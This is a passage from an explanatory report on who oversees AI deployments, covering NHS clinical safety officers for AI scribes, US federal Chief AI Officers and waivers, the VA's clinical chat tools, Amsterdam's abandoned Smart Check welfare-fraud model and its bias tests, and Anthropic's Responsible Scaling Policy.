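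For *Unfit for the future?* (2026), the same researchers analysed the written comments in the responses. Healthcare in Europe reported that they concluded knowledge, governance, process and workforce were all inadequate, and that each failure made the others worse. According to BMJ Group (2026), they want a central body to assess products once, hospitals to handle local risks, and a regulator with the power to enforce the standards. Central assessment would save hundreds of officers from repeating the same work on the same AI scribe, but it could not establish whether clinicians in a particular clinic read their notes before signing. Neither study covered general practice, although Price-Forbes warned GPs as well as hospitals.

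NHS England's own review reached similar conclusions about enforcement. It held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, and participants consistently said the current ways of securing compliance were insufficient. They also identified the governance of AI as a gap in the standards. A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. It included questions on whether to keep the clinical safety officer role, what qualifications to require and whether officers need protected time. NHS England plans to publish a response before it revises the standards.

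### Who the officer answers to

A supplier's officer is paid by the company whose product they review. The hospital's officer is more independent of the supplier and has good reason to read its safety case critically, because the hospital may be liable if the scribe harms someone. The officer's assessment is less independent if the hospital reuses the supplier's analysis. Concentric's template, which hospitals adapt, already lists the hazards, six of them moderate and eight low. This saves time and passes on what the supplier knows about its product, but an officer who changes little more than the hospital's name has not made an independent assessment.

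The hospital's officer also works for an organisation that may badly want the tool. Scribes are meant to give clinicians less paperwork and more time with patients, and national policy favours them. The July 2026 letter reminding boards of their safety duties also announced national support to help hospitals adopt scribes, so NHS England is promoting the products while being responsible for the safety standards.

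Formally, the officer has more power than a bank's model validator. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, official advice from the AI and Digital Regulations Service, tells health organisations not to adopt technology that fails the standards. An officer who refuses to sign should therefore be able to stop a launch. But the survey by Oskrochi and colleagues suggests that hospitals often go ahead without the documents, in which case the officer may never have had a chance to refuse.

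Outsiders seldom see any of this. Researchers had to use freedom of information law just to count the safety case reports, and 36 organisations at first claimed exemptions for some or all of the researchers' questions. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, is independent of hospitals and suppliers. Its inspectors may look at whether a service deploys technology safely, but focus group participants wanted a closer connection between the standards and inspections.

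An officer who is a doctor or nurse answers not only to a manager but also to a professional regulator that neither employer controls, and could point to this when refusing to sign. The consultation included a question on whether experienced people without professional registration should be able to become officers. Allowing this could bring in safety engineers and ease the shortage of time and skills, but the new officers might answer only to their employer.

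## Chief AI Officers and independent reviewers in US federal agencies

Every US federal agency must have a Chief AI Officer, a senior official who promotes the agency's use of AI and oversees its risks. The duties come from memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sent to agencies on 3 April 2025. The memorandum gave agencies a year to apply safeguards to their most consequential uses of AI or stop those uses. The safeguards do not cover the intelligence agencies or AI in national security systems.

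### High-impact AI

Agencies must apply the safeguards only to "high-impact AI". Under Vought's definition, AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with important consequences. The consequences may be legal, material, binding or otherwise significant, and may concern people's rights, safety or access to services, or critical infrastructure and important government assets. AI can meet this definition even if a person reviews each of its outputs.

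The memorandum lists 15 kinds of AI use that are presumed to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding on federal loans and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must tell the Chief AI Officer in writing, and the officer can overrule the official at any time.

Many agencies have made that case by arguing about the words "principal basis". Suppose a tool gives loan applications a fraud score, and an employee reads each file before rejecting anyone. The agency could say that the employee's reading is the principal basis for the decision and the score is only background. But an employee with automation bias may just follow the score. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House,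 says it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would also bring in many minor tools.

### From testing to shutdown

Once an agency classifies a use as high-impact, it must test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice. If a vendor keeps its code and data secret, the agency can query the product and examine the outputs. It can also send the vendor test data and get the results back, but then the vendor is testing its own product.

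The agency must also write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the purpose of the AI and its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. It includes an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

The reviewer must work for the agency and must not have taken part in developing the AI. American bank supervisors also want a model's critics to have expertise and influence, but Vought requires neither. A reviewer could even work for the person who signs to accept the AI's risk. That person must receive the reviewer's comments but can accept the risk regardless of them.

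Vought encourages agencies to choose a signer who is accountable for the results of the programme that uses the AI. The person who accepts the risk then also answers for any harm. But a benefits manager who wants a tool to clear a backlog may care more about the backlog than about the reviewer's doubts.

After launch, the agency must monitor the AI for poor performance, for breaches of privacy or civil rights law, and for changes in the system or in how staff use it. Langevin (2026) points out in *Who Governs Government AI?* that agencies decide for themselves how often and how closely to do this. They must regularly train the AI's operators on that particular system. They must also provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. People affected by a decision should be able to get a timely human review and appeal "when appropriate", and an agency can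 use its existing appeals process. Users and the public should also have a way to give feedback.

If a high-impact use does not comply with these practices, the agency must safely stop using the AI. The memorandum does not name the official who must do this. The Chief AI Officer oversees compliance with the practices and can make a use subject to them by declaring it high-impact, but has no explicit power to stop a use.

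### Pilots and waivers

The Chief AI Officer can exempt a trial from the practices by certifying it as a pilot. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and people should be able to opt out when possible. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable.

The officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular use. A waiver requires an assessment of that system's risks in its setting and a written explanation of why following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must confirm every year that the waiver is still valid, and can revoke it at any time.

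Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the Chief AI Officer reports each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency publishes a summary with the justification. Agencies publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. They can leave out a use for legal reasons but not to avoid embarrassment. They must still publish how many of the omitted uses have waivers and how many practices they have waived for each.

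Some agencies have added their own rules. The National Archives lets its Chief AI Officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review. At the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's shared technology, waiver requests go to both the Chief AI Officer and a senior board, according to Langevin. The Chief AI Officer co-chairs that board, so the board is a weak check on the officer.

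### An advocate who oversees risk

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. According to Langevin's comparison of the two, M-24-10 required agencies to sort risky AI into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses, give the public notice in plain language, look for discrimination in the rights-impacting systems and offer people ways to opt out. The Chief AI Officer or an advisory board had to do the independent evaluation, whereas M-25-21 allows anyone in the agency who did not help develop the AI to do it. Langevin also lists the exemption for pilots as new. Agencies still have to do impact assessments, testing, monitoring and training, and both memorandums let the Chief AI Officer grant waivers.

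According to *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), the Biden administration's rules already called for an officer who would both manage the risks of AI and foster innovation. The Trump administration changed the emphasis. A White House fact sheet on the new policy, *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates" rather than people "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". M-25-21 lists promoting responsible innovation and adoption first among the officer's duties, which also include tracking high-impact uses, overseeing compliance and setting up the independent reviews.

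There is a reasonable argument for having one officer both promote AI and check its risks. Staff are more likely to mention a new project early, when it is still easy to change, to an enthusiast than to someone they expect to say no. An officer who wants AI to succeed also has reason to worry about a tool that could fail in public.

A Chief AI Officer's work on adoption is easier to see than their work on safety. Large agencies have to publish a strategy for expanding their use of AI, and an officer can show progress by launching tools. An officer who stops a tool has little evidence of success, because nobody sees the harm it would have done. The officer is also the agency's main advocate for AI, and can waive safeguards to speed up adoption.

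Many Chief AI Officers have another job. Wang and colleagues, a team from Stanford and a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, searched public sources for the officers of 266 agencies and found 80. Of these, 89 per cent already held another significant post. Chief Information Officers, who run an agency's computer systems, made up 29 per cent of the total, and Chief Data Officers 15 per cent. Only one agency had appointed someone from outside government. Excluding the Defense Department, agencies that asked Congress to fund the officer's work requested an average of $270,000, which might pay for one or two staff.

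These figures are as of 20 October 2024, before M-25-21, and the proportions may have changed since. But M-25-21 still allows agencies to give the role to their Chief Information Officer, who may then be checking the risks of systems that their own staff bought and run.

### What agencies reported in 2026

OMB published a combined inventory on 14 April 2026, 11 days after the deadline for the safeguards. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, about half of which were in operation or on trial. It puts the 2024 total at 1,757, which gives growth of 105 per cent. FedScoop reports growth of nearly 70 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100, so the two apparently used different versions of the 2024 count. Some of the growth also came from a change in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 because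 it began to include research projects.

About 12 per cent of the uses (roughly 430) were high-impact, compared with about 16 per cent that were rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact even though they fell into the listed categories, or about one for every four high-impact uses. Some of those decisions were probably right, since the list is broad and agencies are free to disagree with it. But Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that she found the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow".

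The deadline led to few known shutdowns. In FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters describe what they learned after contacting 28 agencies:

- The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short, and listed one high-impact use.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs answered all the risk questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had retired four others or moved them back to development.
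- NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was not complete.
- The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed high-impact use, which did not yet meet all the requirements. The agency had also removed the high-impact label from a system for managing records.
- The Department of Energy removed the label from two of Microsoft's Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.
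- The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had not published updates. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app with which agents photograph people and check their identity against a database.

Waivers were rare. In one case, the Department of Energy's Chief AI Officer waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. Yet the department classified the tool as not high-impact, and tools in that category need neither the review nor a waiver.

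The small number of waivers might mean that agencies are following the rules, or that they find it easier to decide that a use is not high-impact. A waiver exempts a use only from the practices it names, and the Chief AI Officer has to renew it every year. A decision that a use is not high-impact exempts it from all the practices, and a less senior official can make it.

Outsiders can learn little from the inventories about the quality of the checks. OMB asks nine risk questions about deployed high-impact uses, and only the one about potential effects calls for an answer in the agency's own words. Agencies answer the question about independent review by choosing from a list. The Department of Labor has a form for impact assessments, but the completed assessments do not appear to be public, according to Langevin.

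The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Small Business Administration published no inventory until March 2026, although the reporting requirements had been in development since 2020. Officials could not explain why, and cited missing documents and turnover among the staff responsible. According to FedScoop, the agency was using machine learning to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes by 2021, years before it published an inventory. It has since discontinued that tool, which would probably have fallen into one of the 15 categories listed in M-25-21.

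Agencies may also struggle to find good reviewers. Officials told GAO that they had limited access to data scientists and other experts who can assess how AI systems perform, according to ExecutiveGov's account of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). An agency with a single data scientist will probably want that person to help develop its AI, so the independent reviewer would have to be someone who knows less about the technology.

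### A scribe and two chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, was piloting an AI scribe similar to those in the NHS. It classified the scribe as high-impact and applied the safeguards, although a pilot might have qualified for an exemption. The VA had also given staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and allowed them to enter patients' information. It classified neither tool as high-impact, so none of the required practices applied.

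A clinician can have a chat tool turn the transcript of a patient's visit into a draft note similar to the scribe's. The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, investigated how often staff did this. Nobody could measure it directly, but the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) describes an internal app where staff had shared 135 prompts, or instructions for the tools. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries. The department did not review or test the prompts centrally.

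VA leaders told the inspectors that the tools were like search engines and emphasised each user's responsibility. The inspectors disagreed. A search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that a clinician may copy into a patient's record.

The leaders could cite some support in federal policy. OMB lets agencies report common uses as a group, including drafting documents and summarising long reports. But agencies must report any high-impact use separately, and a faulty summary of a patient's history can do more harm than one of a budget. VA had classified the products without giving enough weight to how staff used them.

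One VA leader also told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". M-25-21 tells agencies to let trained and accountable officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level". With a chat tool, the lowest level is the clinician typing the prompt, who has no data on the tool's error rates and no authority over the tool.

An impact assessment would have had to address the error rates of AI-written clinical notes. The VA Office of Inspector General cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a hallucination rate of 1.5 per cent. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that the AI presents as fact. The researchers considered 44 per cent of the hallucinations major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If these rates apply to each sentence, and clinicians use a chat tool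 to draft 100 notes of 20 sentences each, the drafts would contain about 30 hallucinations, 13 of them major. In the study, the AI also omitted 3.5 per cent of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 per cent of those omissions were major. VA's tools and prompts could be better or worse than the ones in the study, so the assessment would need results from VA's own tests and an estimate of how many errors clinicians catch.

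VA's National Center for Patient Safety would have been the natural choice for an independent reviewer, because it knows how medical errors happen and had not helped to introduce the tools. But the AI teams had not coordinated with it. The centre's AI lead reported only one meeting about AI with the health service's digital office, and said that attempts to make contact had not led to a joint working group.

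VA also did not monitor the tools. Its patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors searched it and found no mention of AI. That is weak evidence about how many errors the tools caused, because the reporting form had no category for AI and VA could not identify which records staff had written with it. If a chat tool left out an allergy and the patient received the wrong drug, staff might report a medication error without knowing that AI had contributed.

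The Chief AI Officer's team had helped to spread the tools by sharing tips for writing prompts and running an online forum for VA GPT that had nearly 11,000 active users over 90 days. Under M-25-21, the Chief AI Officer was also responsible for the process that should have identified the clinical uses as high-impact. The inspectors found that VA leaders had prioritised rapid access over safeguards that the leaders considered impractical. This is only one department, but critics of the double role would expect this kind of failure.

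In January 2026, ahead of the final report, VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. VA then gave the patient safety centre a place on an AI subcommittee, and the centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. In April, the department told FedScoop that it had complied with OMB's requirements. That claim could be true of the 90 uses on its list without covering the chat tools.

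In its final report on 11 June, the VA Office of Inspector General recommended that the head of the health service define the permitted clinical uses of chat tools, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to them, and include AI in patient safety monitoring. He agreed to the first recommendation "in principle" and to the other two outright, and set April 2027 as the target date for all three. The two AI offices that had supported clinical use of the tools co-chair the working group that will produce the guidance.

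The inspector general is closer to an independent monitor than anyone else in this case. The office published its criticism with the department's reply, but it can only recommend changes and follow up on them. Its staff also used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence for the report. They said they checked the output against the sources and that their use was not high-impact because the AI was not the principal basis for their decisions.

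## Amsterdam's test of a welfare-fraud model

Before relying on Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, Amsterdam did most of the checks that Veterans Affairs had skipped for its chat tools. The city tested the model for bias, brought in outside reviewers, consulted welfare clients and ran a limited trial on real applicants. The trial went badly, and the city abandoned the model. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

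### Taking over the first look

A caseworker in Amsterdam reviews each new welfare application and sends the suspicious ones to the city's investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. The applicant may wait longer for money during the investigation. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworker's initial review. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. Officials projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. Officials also had in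 mind the childcare benefits scandal, in which the national government used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, leading it to resign in 2021.

Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", meaning it probably contained a significant error, intentional or not. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each input added to the score. A score above 0.56 led to an investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical companion to the joint story.

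The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. First, the city admitted that investigators were partly subjective in judging which cases were investigation-worthy, so the model could learn any prejudice in their judgements. Second, more than half of the training files were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

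### The first bias test

In May 2022 the city's analysts tried the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators looked again at the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

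The analysts then ran the same test on the caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

"Wrongly flagged" can mean several things, and a model can be fair on one measure and unfair on another. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

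| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

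Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

Equalising one measure usually makes another worse. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flags 346, 137 of them wrongly. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flags 530, 177 of them wrongly. If the developers cut the 177 to 137 without losing any correct flags, the false positive shares would be equal. But 28 per cent of the flags on non-Dutch applicants would then be wrong, compared with 40 per cent for Dutch applicants, so the gap in the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) would grow from 6 percentage points to 12.

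The underlying reason is that the two groups had different rates of applications that merited investigation. The figures in the table imply rates of about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others, at least in the judgement of the city's investigators. When such rates differ, no realistic model can be equal on all four measures, so somebody has to choose which ones to prioritise.

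### Reweighting

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each old file counted in training. They gave less weight to investigation-worthy files of people with a non-Western nationality and more to those of people with a Western one. They did the reverse for files where nothing was wrong.

Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western files and 45 of 100 Western files are investigation-worthy. The developers would count each of the 60 as 0.875 of a file and each of the 45 as about 1.17, which brings both totals to 52.5. They would then adjust the weights of the remaining files so that each group still adds up to 100. In the weighted data, nationality is no longer related to whether a file is investigation-worthy.

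The correction worked on the old applications. People with Western and non-Western nationalities now had almost the same false positive share, and the city measured a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy over the caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. The bias against men remained, and Lighthouse Reports later found that a bias against full-time parents, which the city had not checked for, had grown when measured by the false positive rate.

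### Advisers and clients

Smart Check also passed most of its outside reviews, with approval from the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. Staff completed a human rights assessment and a data protection assessment, which EU law requires for risky uses of personal data. The model's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, claimed that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics". In the entry, the city also promised work instructions and training against automation bias, and said an employee would check each case before any full investigation.

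Hans de Zwart, a former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had advised the city informally for almost two years and disagreed with all of this. He wrote to officials that correcting a model for nationality could still leave it unfair to migrant women, and correcting it for migrant women could still leave it unfair to those in certain postcodes. Fairness is also harder to test for each smaller group, because the group contains fewer people.

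The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare clients and interest-group representatives, had objected even earlier. City staff first presented the plan to it in late 2021, and in March 2022, two months before the first bias test, the council advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's data to find so few was "disproportionate". According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the council also objected to using age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control over such algorithms.

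The council's figure is at least plausible. If caseworkers flagged about 7 per cent of people and more than half of the investigations found nothing, roughly 3 per cent of people had something wrong with their applications, including honest mistakes.

The developers responded to advice by removing age and reducing the number of inputs, but they continued despite advice not to build the model. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. If he was right, as he may well have been, the consultation could improve the model but had little chance of preventing it.

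### The pilot

The city ran the pilot from April to August 2023, according to its research site, or from June to August, according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. This was still a pre-deployment evaluation, since the city had not decided whether to adopt Smart Check, but the people the model flagged now faced real investigations.

The model was meant to flag fewer people than the caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and it was hardly any better at finding the right ones. The bias had also reversed. On the city's own measure, the false positive share, the model was now biased against Dutch nationals, and it was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

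The model produced extra flags because the developers had trained it on files where cases worth investigating were common, which made a threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. The reweighting may not have carried over to new applicants. Smart Check did not use nationality as an input, so the reweighting could only change how it used inputs that correlated with nationality in the old files, such as assets and addresses. If those correlations were weaker or different among the pilot's applicants, the same reweighting could overcorrect.

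Chance may also explain part of the result. Suppose 800 of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 80 of them. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 of the 800 women. A model that treated men and women equally would produce a gap that large, in either direction, in about one pilot out of six.

That may be why the city's evaluation was milder than the journalists' account. openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more convincing on performance because they published detailed results, while the city's summary has none. But their results also came from the city, because privacy law prevented officials from sharing individual records. The reporters instead wrote tests for officials to run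 on the real data, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. When the city ran these tests, it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

Accounts of the pilot also differ on whether people reviewed the same applications as the model. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. The technical companion describes the model as having fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so that nobody could compare the two on the same applications. If the second account is right, any claim that Smart Check was better or worse than the caseworkers depends on their record from an earlier period, with different applicants.

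### The decision to stop

De Zwart formally advised the city to end the project in early November 2023. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. He could not be certain that the model did not discriminate, and later said he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias". De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. At the pilot's pace, that would have added about 4,000 to 6,000 applications, probably enough to show whether the gap between women and men was real. It would also have exposed those applicants to a model the city already suspected of bias. The city council agreed with the alderman on 17 April 2024.

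The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but warned that this was an estimate because existing staff had done much of the work. The cost was small compared with the projected savings. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

Neither a model like this nor the caseworkers could meet a standard of certainty. A larger pilot can reduce doubt about how the model treats women or Dutch nationals, but there will always be another group that nobody has tested, as de Zwart had pointed out. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the local audit office dated 10 October, the mayor and aldermen agreed to decide for themselves whether algorithms were fair and to approve high-risk ones. They also promised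 to discuss with the city council how far bias could be ruled out, but not until the first half of 2024. The letter does not mention Smart Check, and by then Groot Wassink had already had to choose a standard for it.

### Success or wasted effort

The case is arguably an evaluation that worked. The city tested an idea on a limited number of people, got a bad result and stopped, although it had spent years on the project and much of the team wanted to continue. A desk review, which examines documents and old data without live use, would probably have approved Smart Check, and several reviewers did approve it. The reweighted model was fair by the city's chosen measure and seemed more accurate than the caseworkers. The city learned that the bias could reverse only when it tried the model on new applicants.

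But a better desk review could have found some of the faults. It was visible in the data that more than half the cases in the training set were worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged 7 per cent of applicants. The bias against parents was visible too. The city could also have tested the model on new applications without acting on its scores, as it had on the old ones. Investigators could have checked the flagged files and a sample of the unflagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. They could have found most of the same problems this way without putting anyone through a needless investigation, although they would have learned less about how staff respond to the scores in real work.

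The Participation Council's members thought the result confirmed what they had said at the start. Anke van der Vliet, one of the longest-serving, said the risk of discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" they had not wanted a pilot. Their main objection was that it was wrong to score every applicant in order to find a few bad applications, and they would presumably have objected even if the pilot had gone perfectly. This was a political question that no bias test could answer. The elected city council could have voted on it in 2022, before the city spent money on the pilot or investigated anyone because of a score. Instead, its members heard about the pilot in March 2023, the month officials had set for it to begin. IJmker felt that they were "being informed" rather than asked.

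The council's advice also left the problem of bias unsolved, because the alternative to Smart Check was the caseworkers' existing process, which the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the cancellation "a decision to go back to the analog process". Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, and said the clients had always said so. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

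## Release decisions inside AI laboratories

Frontier laboratories are companies that build the most capable AI models. Unlike the alderman who stopped Smart Check, an elected politician with nothing to sell, the people who decide whether to release these models work for the company that will earn money from them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each published rules for these decisions. In 2026, Anthropic dropped the strictest promise in its rules, and OpenAI released one model at its highest level of danger and then withheld the next.

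### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, is a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks from AI, such as threats to human existence. One staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is responsible for carrying it out. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources, and interprets the policy where it is unclear.

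Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The company's own experts assess what the models can do, how they behave and how well the safeguards work. Other staff then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and these criticisms, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release.

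The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Suppose those other models already create a 2 per cent chance of some disaster, and a new Claude would raise it to 2.1 per cent. If ten companies each justified an increase of that size this way, the chance would rise to about 3 per cent.

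When Anthropic releases a model between Risk Reports, it publishes a separate risk analysis only if it decides that the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If only its own staff use a model, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research.

Some of the strictest rules apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example of doubling, gains in computing power and efficiency that normally multiply to a factor of 9 in a year would instead reach a factor of 81, the equivalent of two normal years.

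In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace would not count toward the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. The company argues that a steady trend might continue. That is reasonable, but the officer and the chief executive propose changes to the threshold, which determines how many restrictions they face. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust.

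An outside review is compulsory only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review, and it approves the reviewers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has questioned the methods of one Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low.

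### Reporting a breach

An Anthropic employee who thinks the company has broken its policy can report this by name or anonymously. The Responsible Scaling Officer receives these reports, but staff can instead go to an executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. In February, Anthropic (2026) added a way for staff to ask informally about a possible violation.

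Anthropic promises to investigate each report and to protect the person who made it from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly summary of the reports, including unfounded ones, and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. The company may tell the public about such a breach but does not promise to.

Until July, everyone at Anthropic with regular clearance was supposed to receive the complete Risk Report. Anthropic now promises the complete version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest of the regular-clearance staff. It says some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. But the policy also relies on employees to object if the public version hides something important, and fewer of them can now compare it with the complete report.

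About once a year, Anthropic hires an outside firm to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The firm could confirm that the chief executive and the officer approved a Risk Report, but its job does not include judging whether they should have. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses. One round of tests was three days late, which hardly matters. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which is more serious because weak testing makes a model look safer than it is. The company judged that the risk from this was low.

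### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, if the company could not introduce the required safeguards immediately, it could use temporary measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level. If it could not do that either, it was supposed to stop. Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, removed that obligation.

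Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

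Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on what its competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety measures, and delay until it does |
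| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, although Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for the change. The company could pause in that case, and says it would strongly consider doing so when safety required it. It could also go ahead, as long as the board and the trust approved any argument that relied heavily on marginal risk.

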